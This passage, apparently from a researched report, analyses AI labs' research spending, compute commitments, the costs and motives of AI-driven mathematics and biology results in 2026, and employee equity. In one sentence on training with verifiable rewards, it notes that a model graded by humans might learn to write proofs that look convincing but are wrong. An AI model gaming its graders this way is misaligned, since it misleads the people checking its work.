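Companies report research and development as a single line. At Anthropic, this line covers compute for training new models and running experiments, staff use of Claude, and researchers' pay. The cost of running Claude for paying customers falls under cost of revenue, and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude count as sales and marketing.

Compute is the largest part of research spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated how Anthropic divided its $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, for training, research and internal use.

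Most of this spending is research only in the accounting sense. The newsletter OnlyCFO noted in *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026) that models released in the six months to September brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. An ordinary software company can write a program and sell it for years, but Anthropic would probably lose many of its customers to competitors quite soon if it stopped developing new models. Much of its research spending is therefore closer to a running cost of the current business than to an investment in distant discoveries, and almost no shareholder would cut it.

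OnlyCFO also calculated what Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, would be if half of its research spending counted as a cost of revenue. It would fall from about 85.4 per cent to 55.5 per cent. The difference, 29.9 per cent of the $16.29 billion in revenue, is $4.87 billion, so total research spending must have been about $9.7 billion. This is consistent with the other costs in the filing. Total operating costs were $17.0 billion, including $2.4 billion for serving customers and $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration.

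OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. The cost to OpenAI is presumably much lower, about $90,000 a year if its margins were like Anthropic's. But when customers are waiting for compute, the list price is the better measure of what the company gives up. A mathematician who uses as much AI as the median researcher could then displace $600,000 of sales a year, even if the extra electricity costs very little.

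### Research spending per dollar of revenue

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. Anthropic spent about five times as much on research in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If it spent about $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, as calculated above, it spent about $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

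| | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Research per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 7.81 | $2.11 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | 19.18 | $1.47 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | about 2 | about $1.70 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | about 9.7 | about $0.60 |

Comparing OpenAI's 2025 figures with Anthropic's 2026 figures would exaggerate the difference, because both companies were growing so fast. In 2025 their ratios were fairly similar. The companies may also separate research from other costs differently.

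Both ratios fell while research spending rose, because revenue grew even faster. If Anthropic's ratio falls again in its first year as a public company, the fall will continue a trend that began well before the listing, so it won't be evidence that shareholders forced a cut. A fall in research spending itself would be much stronger evidence of that.

OpenAI spent a total of $34 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its operating loss was therefore about $21 billion. In 2024, its research spending alone exceeded revenue by $4.1 billion, so its operating loss was at least that large.

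OpenAI's costs other than research came to nearly $15 billion in 2025, including close to $6 billion for sales and marketing. This was almost $2 billion more than its revenue, so investors in effect paid for all of its research and some of its other costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $9 billion left after costs other than research, which covered all but $693 million of its research spending. A loss of investor confidence in 2025 would have threatened OpenAI's whole research budget, though its position may have improved since. At Anthropic, a fall in sales would now be a more immediate danger than a loss of investor confidence.

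### Why totals for compute commitments differ

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. Published totals for these promises range from $266 billion to $895 billion. The totals differ in what they include and in their dates, and the early ones went out of date within weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), for instance, used a draft prospectus from before the public filing.

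| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion (Tom's Hardware) | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June, without equipment leases |
| $417 billion (Hindustan Times) | Agreements made since the end of 2025 |
| About $450 billion (Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz) | Cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years |
| $518 billion (Reuters) | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the draft prospectus |
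| $630 billion (Tully) | Seven contracts described in the October filing |
| $782–807 billion (Tom's Hardware) | All the deals named in the October filing, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion (Rijo) | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Leases explain much of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Adding these to the minimum purchases gives about $587 billion. Agreements made after June added roughly $245 billion, bringing the total to about $832 billion. Contracts also grew between filings, with the commitment to Google's cloud business rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week.

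Anthropic's commitments also differ in how binding they are. It could spend up to $120.5 billion renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI business by 2029, but from early 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Its $110 billion agreement with Amazon sets a minimum that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully estimated that 70 per cent of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, could not be cancelled.

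Tom's Hardware calculated that the five largest deals would cost Anthropic an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. That was more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate, and is about one and a half times revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year.

Under these contracts, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips if sales disappointed, so stopping a research project would save little beyond salaries unless the company could sell the chip time to someone else. Unprofitable research could therefore cost least in a slump, when chips would otherwise sit idle, and most in a boom. But a severe slump could leave the company short of cash and force it to cut whatever it could, including staff. For now, demand exceeds supply. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained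 environment", so customers would probably have paid for any chip time used for research.

### Safety research and science programmes

Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). It warned investors that the returns on this research were unclear and that the work competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The research totals reported from the public filing don't show how much goes to safety or to science programmes.

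In a blog post, Anthropic said that safety accounted for 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share of the compute used for the AI-driven part of that work was 12 per cent. If 6 per cent were typical of the first half of the year, safety research would have used about $360 million of the $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use. This estimate is rough, because one week may not be typical and Anthropic chose which week to publish. It also leaves out salaries, which may be a larger part of the cost of safety research than of training large models.

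There isn't even a sample week for mathematics or biology. The hypothetical mathematics programme in the earlier funding example cost $60 million, about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's research spending in half a year. The company could start or cancel several programmes of that size without any visible effect on its accounts. Anthropic also uses a single pool of compute for all its work and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool. So if managers moved chips from a safety or science team to a product team, the kind of hidden cut that Stein's model predicts, no published total would change.

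Anthropic's first results as a listed company will be its annual figures for 2026, and only the last six weeks of that year came after the listing. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have been public for longer, having listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Higher research spending at either company could reflect the money its listing raised, as at the companies in need of cash that Acharya and Xu studied. It therefore wouldn't show that shareholders had stayed out of the choice of research.

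SpaceX's spending is even harder to interpret, because a total for the whole group would combine rocket and satellite development with xAI's. Its contract with Anthropic is more informative. Once SpaceX has delivered all the promised chips, which it expects to do in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month for capacity that xAI could otherwise use to train and study its own models. A listed owner under pressure to show revenue might well sell that capacity, but a private owner might too if it had more chips than its researchers could use.

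## Mathematics and biology programmes that earn little or no revenue

Company accounts don't show what a science programme costs, but OpenAI has published enough about its mathematics work to allow a rough estimate. During 2026 its models solved hundreds of open problems, some decades old, and the company gave the solutions away.

### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

OpenAI tests new models on unsolved problems during development. In May, one of these tests led to a disproof of the 80-year-old Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten more problems, each of which had gone at least a decade without progress on its main result.

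The Navier–Stokes result followed on 8 September. The equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could speed up without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's model proved that a fluid can speed up in this way, in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks.

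OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company started training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other problems. The model ran as many agents at once, divided into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

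After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier version of the problem, for a fluid with no friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the frictionless solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

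The agents built on an approach that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing without AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Their work cost OpenAI nothing. This is an example of a company using outside knowledge because it has the staff and models to do so.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups of related results, after trying its model on about 4,000 problems, Hindustan Times reported. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 per cent of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions to special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs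 and repaired 14.

The most celebrated result was a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December.

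### What the results cost

AI companies measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and charge customers per million. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems in that effort. OpenAI hasn't given a price per token for the internal model, so any estimate has to assume one. At $10 per million,

130,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $1.3 million

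and at $30 the answer is $3.9 million. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the public price of GPT-6 Astra and got $15 million for all 300 billion tokens, which implies $50 per million.

| Tokens written | At $10 per million | At $30 per million | At $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 130 billion | $1.3 million | $3.9 million | $6.5 million |
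| All problems tried, 300 billion | $3 million | $9 million | $15 million |

OpenAI's own statements are consistent with most of this range. Its executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it was several million. Truthout's opinion article *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* gives a figure of $15–20 million.

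OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. The $3.9 million estimate is about 0.02 per cent of that, and even $20 million is about 0.1 per cent.

These figures leave out several costs, and some of the omissions matter more than others:

- **Reading.** The 130 billion tokens are only those the agents wrote. They also read one another's messages and a good deal of the internet. Companies usually charge less for text a model reads, but there may have been far more of it.
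- **Training the model.** This probably cost far more than the run itself. But OpenAI plans to release the model, so it would have paid for the training without any interest in fluid equations.
- **Staff.** Thirty mathematicians at, say, $1 million a year each would cost more than any of the estimates above.
- **Displaced compute.** If customers were waiting for the same chips, the $50 price is the best guide of the three.
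- **Failed runs.** More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, most of which the agents didn't solve.

The estimated cost of the October results depends a good deal on whether failed attempts are counted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost of this at $100 to $1,000, which would put the 372 results at between $37,000 and $372,000. But if each of the roughly 4,000 attempts used as much compute as a success, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

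The same doubt applies to the ten solutions in August, which OpenAI said cost less than $2,000 each. As Willison (2026) pointed out, the company didn't say how often it had spent $2,000 and found nothing.

### Curiosity

AI companies do science themselves as well as selling tools to scientists, whereas they sell their services to accountants without opening accountancy firms. *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, an Economist article published by Hindustan Times, discusses why. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, said that he wanted "to understand what's going on here in the universe". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the idea that the company's science is corporate philanthropy. He said that many of its researchers used to be scientists or mathematicians and still want to discover things.

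There is no reason to doubt them, and curiosity explains more than it might seem to. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Each of August's ten solutions cost less than that, so a researcher who wanted to know the answer could have tried one without anybody noticing the expense. The Navier–Stokes run is different because somebody had to assign 10,000 agents to one project for days. Altman attributed that decision to curiosity too, but curiosity about whether OpenAI's model could match what he had heard about Anthropic's.

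### Testing and training

Companies need hard tests to tell whether a new model is better than the last, and models now score too well on many of the old tests for those tests to show a difference. OpenAI widened its testing on open problems for this reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Open problems are also useful because a model can't have memorised the answers.

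The October release looks very much like a test. OpenAI put most of the 4,000 problems through one fixed procedure, which suits measuring a model much better than solving a particular problem. The Navier–Stokes effort also started as an evaluation, but once the frictionless problem was solved, OpenAI moved its agents to the most promising target and gave them ideas, as a team does when it wants to solve a problem.

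Mathematics is useful for training because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes 100 proofs and Lean accepts five. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those five and less likely to reason as it did in the other 95. Nobody has to read the proofs. Human graders would be slow and expensive, and the model might learn to write proofs that look convincing but are wrong. Such proofs are much less likely to get past Lean, although someone must still check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

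This method works only if some attempts succeed. If all 100 fail, the checker marks them all the same and the model learns nothing about which were closer. The best training problems are therefore ones the model solves some of the time. Navier–Stokes is a poor training problem because it took thousands of agents working together to solve it once, but many of the October problems could be good ones. The Economist's article mentions speculation that the October papers were themselves a by-product of training. OpenAI calls the work an evaluation, but it could be both, because a company can test a model on a set of problems and later train on the ones it solved.

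### Whether mathematical skill carries over

A company that sells coding tools and office assistants gains little from a model that is good only at proofs, so the value of training on mathematics depends on whether the skill carries over to other tasks. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the industry as committing extraordinary resources to the idea that it does.

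Bubeck argued for this on OpenAI's podcast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. A proof can require days of consistent reasoning, and one mistake ruins it, so a model that can write long proofs must be able to find and correct its own errors. That ability would also help in biology or materials science. He compared training models on mathematics to teaching it to students who will never write a proof at work. He also said that OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics.

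Simultaneous gains in mathematics and biology do not by themselves show that practising one helps with the other, because the same general method could improve a model at both. The same problem applies to the new model's results on OpenAI's benchmarks, which included mathematics and which the company called unprecedented. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with equal compute, one with mathematics and one without, and compare them on other tasks.

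A study by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and colleagues comes closer to this, although it concerns biology. They trained a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions and answers about protein folding. The model improved at spatial, scientific and general reasoning, according to The Economist. This gives some support to the idea that scientific training carries over, but the study is preliminary, and practice on protein questions may not work the same way as practice on proofs.

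But there is also evidence that models' skill at one task still doesn't always carry over to even closely related ones. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that around the time OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, AI tools were still bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". Models have improved enormously since, but Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who worked on the frictionless problem with AI, called the first AI-written proof his collaborator sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Finding a proof and explaining it are closely related for a human mathematician, but a checker rewards only finding it.

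So some of the skill probably carries over, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. OpenAI's managers seem to believe that a lot of it does, and that belief matters more for explaining their budget than whether it is correct.

### Recruitment

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in late July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, according to Coda Story. Ernest Ryu, who used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimisation, left a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, to join OpenAI.

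It is hard to tell what drew them. Tsimerman made his announcement before OpenAI published its August solutions or solved Navier–Stokes, so those results can't have attracted him. He had also written extensively about his fear that AI could kill everyone, which may have been reason enough to want a job at an AI company. Mathematicians presumably prefer an employer that lets them do mathematics, but hiring also helps to create the programme, because once a company employs several leading mathematicians, they will want to try its models on the problems they know.

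### Publicity and rivalry

OpenAI said that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes proof was to report on the progress of its models, and that it didn't intend to claim the $1 million prize. Hindustan Times described mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI spent close to $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, about 300 times the highest estimate of what the Navier–Stokes effort cost.

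In June, more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities and pointed to companies' commercial incentive to overstate them. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, told AFP that the companies were using mathematics "to attract investment" (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Straits Times). Events over the summer and autumn have made the warning about hype outdated, but Harris's claim about motive doesn't depend on it, since a real breakthrough should attract investors better than an exaggerated one.

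The evidence for rivalry is stronger, because it comes from OpenAI. The rumour of 1 September was about Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI began after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." In fact, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the frictionless problem after almost a year's work with both companies' models.

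Later events also suggest rivalry, though the two sides describe them differently. Buckmaster said that Bubeck had pushed to leave Alpöge off the author list because of his employer. OpenAI said it had offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had learned from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at their data and that the two proofs differ significantly, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

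The dispute spoiled much of the publicity, and OpenAI could lose customers among scientists who fear that it will finish their work first. Willison thought that OpenAI had seen a chance to show off its latest model and had not thought hard about how this would look. A company carefully planning a campaign for investors would probably have given more thought to how scientists would react.

### Later profit

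The laboratories sell almost none of their mathematical work. Quanta Magazine noted that the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed.

An October result on matrix multiplication shows how mathematics research might pay, and why it usually doesn't. Matrix multiplication combines large grids of numbers and takes up most of the computing in AI. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two grids of n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. OpenAI's model found a method in which the number grows only as n to the power 2.25. For a grid with 10,000 rows, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion, but the billion must be multiplied by a constant, which is usually enormous in methods of this kind. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that nobody has yet found a case where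 the new method is faster in practice. If someone did, OpenAI could save a lot of money on chips, but so could Google and Anthropic, because OpenAI has published the method.

Companies have better ways to keep the profit from biology than from mathematics. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to build on AlphaFold, is designing drugs for cancer and for heart and immune conditions, using a newer system that predicts biochemical reactions. According to The Economist's article, it has 17 candidate molecules under development and will start to earn a return when drug companies turn them into medicines. Most candidate drugs fail, so this may take years. But a company can patent a molecule, and it can release the shapes of 200 million proteins for free while keeping the drugs it designs with them.

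Work in both fields could also lead to profit indirectly, because a model that can do research in mathematics or biology may also be able to do research on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems to be fully capable of developing better AI systems by 2028. If he is right, labs could gain far more from the practice models get on proofs than from the proofs themselves.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes

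Anthropic made its most prominent scientific announcement in September. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had used Claude to find a potential successor to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

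Anthropic's search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, compared with about 880,000 for OpenAI if its 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours. If agents at both companies cost the same per hour, Anthropic's search cost less than $100,000 at the prices assumed above of $10 to $30 per million tokens.

The search is cheap, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work, and in early October nobody yet knew what these did. The training motive is therefore weaker than in mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, because Claude's answer can't be checked quickly and with certainty. The commercial motive is stronger, because a useful gene-editing tool could be worth a great deal and its owner could patent it.

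A dispute over credit followed, as it had after the Navier–Stokes proof. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

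If that is correct, the simplest explanation is that two teams searched similar data with the same tool and found the same thing. But Mestre's suspicion is still relevant to motive. The impressive part of the announcement was what Claude could do alone, and a search that people steered towards a promising family of enzymes is weaker evidence of that. A company that does science to advertise its model therefore has a good reason to play down the human part, while one that is interested in the enzymes themselves has little reason to care who steered. The public evidence does not establish how much people steered the search.

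### Mathematicians' objections

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published an open letter on 11 September, and one of them posted it on his blog (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them because solving one has usually required a new idea. Mathematicians then spend years explaining and simplifying the idea until students can learn it. A rush of solutions without good explanations, or credit to earlier work, could produce many true statements but little understanding. More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week.

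Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the idea of understanding has changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and a community could interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a fair answer to the worry about difficulty, but it doesn't address the worry about pace. Interpreting 722 papers takes a long time and many people, most of whom don't work for the company that released them.

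OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine unpaid members. One member, Hairer (2026), stressed in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they had signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. Hairer had signed the medallists' letter, while another member, Timothy Gowers, had publicly explained why he didn't.

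AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), first ask companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Companies that do so anyway should publish the results promptly and not use them as "marketing vehicles". For each result, they should disclose the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and how many similar problems the model failed to solve. They should also pay for the work of understanding the proofs, without controlling that work.

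OpenAI did part of this a week later. It published the number of problems tried and the average compute used, but gave prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences. It turned down the request to stop, saying it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics "so we can accelerate developing the tools to advance those fields".

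This reply is some of the best evidence about motive because it shows what OpenAI would and wouldn't give up. Disclosure and workshops required little sacrifice. Waiting until a model is public before trying it on hard problems would deprive the company of a test during development, when the results are most useful. Waiting would also delay the publicity, but OpenAI could have kept nearly all the publicity by announcing the proofs on the day it released the model.

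Other mathematicians disagreed about how to respond. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the October release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (The Indian Express, *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*). Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended lasting partnerships with companies, provided that the mathematical community guides them (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). If the Association's view spread, science programmes would lose much of their value for hiring and reputation, two of the benefits that can make unprofitable work worth funding.

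### Whether the timing points to a financial motive

All this happened in the year when AI companies went to the stock market, which makes it tempting to connect the two.

| 2026 | Science | Listings and funding |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | OpenAI disproves the Erdős conjecture | OpenAI and Anthropic file draft prospectuses, and SpaceX lists |
| August | OpenAI solves ten open problems | OpenAI's finance chief tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 |
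| September | OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic announces its enzymes | OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 |
| October–November | OpenAI publishes 722 papers | Anthropic lists, and OpenAI raises $15 billion privately |
| December | OpenAI disproves the Poincaré conjecture in its smooth four-dimensional form | OpenAI remains private |

The May result fits a financial motive best. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* noted that the result came as OpenAI was reportedly about to file for an IPO. But the timing is weak evidence, because both companies announced something almost every week that year. If OpenAI had produced mathematics mainly to prepare investors for its listing, it should have published less after postponing the listing, but it published far more.

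That doesn't rule out a financial motive, because private companies need investors too. OpenAI sought $30 billion that autumn and raised half of it, at a lower valuation than it wanted. The people deciding whether to invest would have heard about Navier–Stokes. A company that still expects to list in 2027 also has a reason to build its reputation early.

A simpler explanation for the autumn timing is that the new model had become available. OpenAI began training it on 28 August, used it on Navier–Stokes four days later and reported over 100 solved problems by 21 September, a pace that surprised its own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company could hardly have published these results in the spring, when it was preparing to file, because the model didn't exist yet.

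Anthropic did list its shares, but the timing of its September announcement does not establish a financial motive. The announcement came two months before trading began, as one would expect if the motive were financial. However, the law at the time restricted what the company could say to promote its shares, and nobody has shown that Anthropic chose the date with investors in mind.

The decision to attempt Navier–Stokes came hours or days after a rumour that Anthropic might already have solved the problem. No financial deadline fell that week. Executives may still have wanted to impress investors, as they usually do, but it was the rumour that set 10,000 agents to work.

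## Employees' shares, resignations and research priorities

Many of the people who choose what an AI laboratory studies also own shares in it. Even if no outside investor complains, these shares can affect research by influencing who stays, what staff say in public and which projects they prefer.

### What shares could do to a researcher's choices

Unvested shares give researchers a financial reason to stay. In a hypothetical case, a researcher joins with shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest each year. If the share price quadruples, each further year in the job brings $4 million on top of salary, and a researcher who resigns over a cancelled project forfeits all the shares that have not yet vested.

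If vesting keeps people in their jobs, resignations should bunch just after vesting dates. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with a researcher who had just resigned. OpenAI dropped a similar rule for new staff, The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025. A jump in resignations after six months at Anthropic but not at OpenAI would be fairly good evidence that vesting has this effect. However, neither company publishes when employees join and leave.

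Employees normally keep vested shares when they leave, so these shares don't tie them to the job, but they do give former employees a reason not to damage the company's reputation. Researchers could test for this effect by checking whether people criticise a company more after they have sold their shares, or after it has given up any power to take the shares back. Silence alone is weak evidence, since a former employee may have no complaints or may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

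Shares give most researchers little reason to prefer profitable projects. Someone with $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.75 trillion gains about $5,700 if a project adds $1 billion to the company's value, far less than a promotion is worth. A founder who owns 1 per cent gains $10 million from the same project, so any distortion of research priorities should come mainly from the few people who set budgets. Internal records could provide evidence of this if they showed that managers with large holdings moved more staff to products than managers with small holdings in similar jobs.

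Finally, people may leave once they are rich, as the inventors in Bernstein's study may have done after their companies went public. If so, departures should rise after a tender offer or lock-up release among employees who had a lot of shares to sell, but not among recent recruits. Wealth could also help unprofitable research, because a researcher who doesn't need the salary can refuse to work on anything else.

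### November 2023: staff demand Altman's return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back.

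Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff "who held valuable equity in the company". Altman had helped design OpenAI's structure to protect the company from market incentives, and under it the directors had no duty to increase profits. But they couldn't run a laboratory without researchers, and the researchers had a financial interest in Altman's return. The tender offer later went ahead.

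It is hard to say how much that interest mattered. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so roughly half the staff at the time of the letter were too new to have much to sell, and most of them must have signed too. Their unvested shares would have lost value if the company had collapsed. But employees also had other reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, many employees liked Altman, and it is uncomfortable to refuse to sign a letter that nearly every colleague has signed. Microsoft had also promised to match the pay of anyone who moved. The letter would be more informative if fewer people had signed, because one could then check whether those with more vested shares were more likely to sign.

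### May 2024: vested shares and the promise not to criticise

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

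Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and were signed by Altman and other executives. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

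The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers, which gave it a second form of control. At a private company, exclusion can make shares nearly worthless to their owner for years. In June, after CNBC reported that former employees faced lower limits on sales, OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff equally.

OpenAI had tied shares to silence in a contract, so the link needs no statistical evidence, but it is less clear how much criticism the contract prevented. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. All the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, which suggests that people with jobs and unvested shares still felt exposed after the company had released former employees from the restriction.

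Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also included such promises. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested shares and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The share sales of 2025 and 2026

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had several chances to sell shares before Anthropic listed. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives the terms of Anthropic's 2025 sale, and The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* covers Anthropic's 2026 sale and OpenAI's 2025 sale.

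| Sale | Company's valuation | Amount | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
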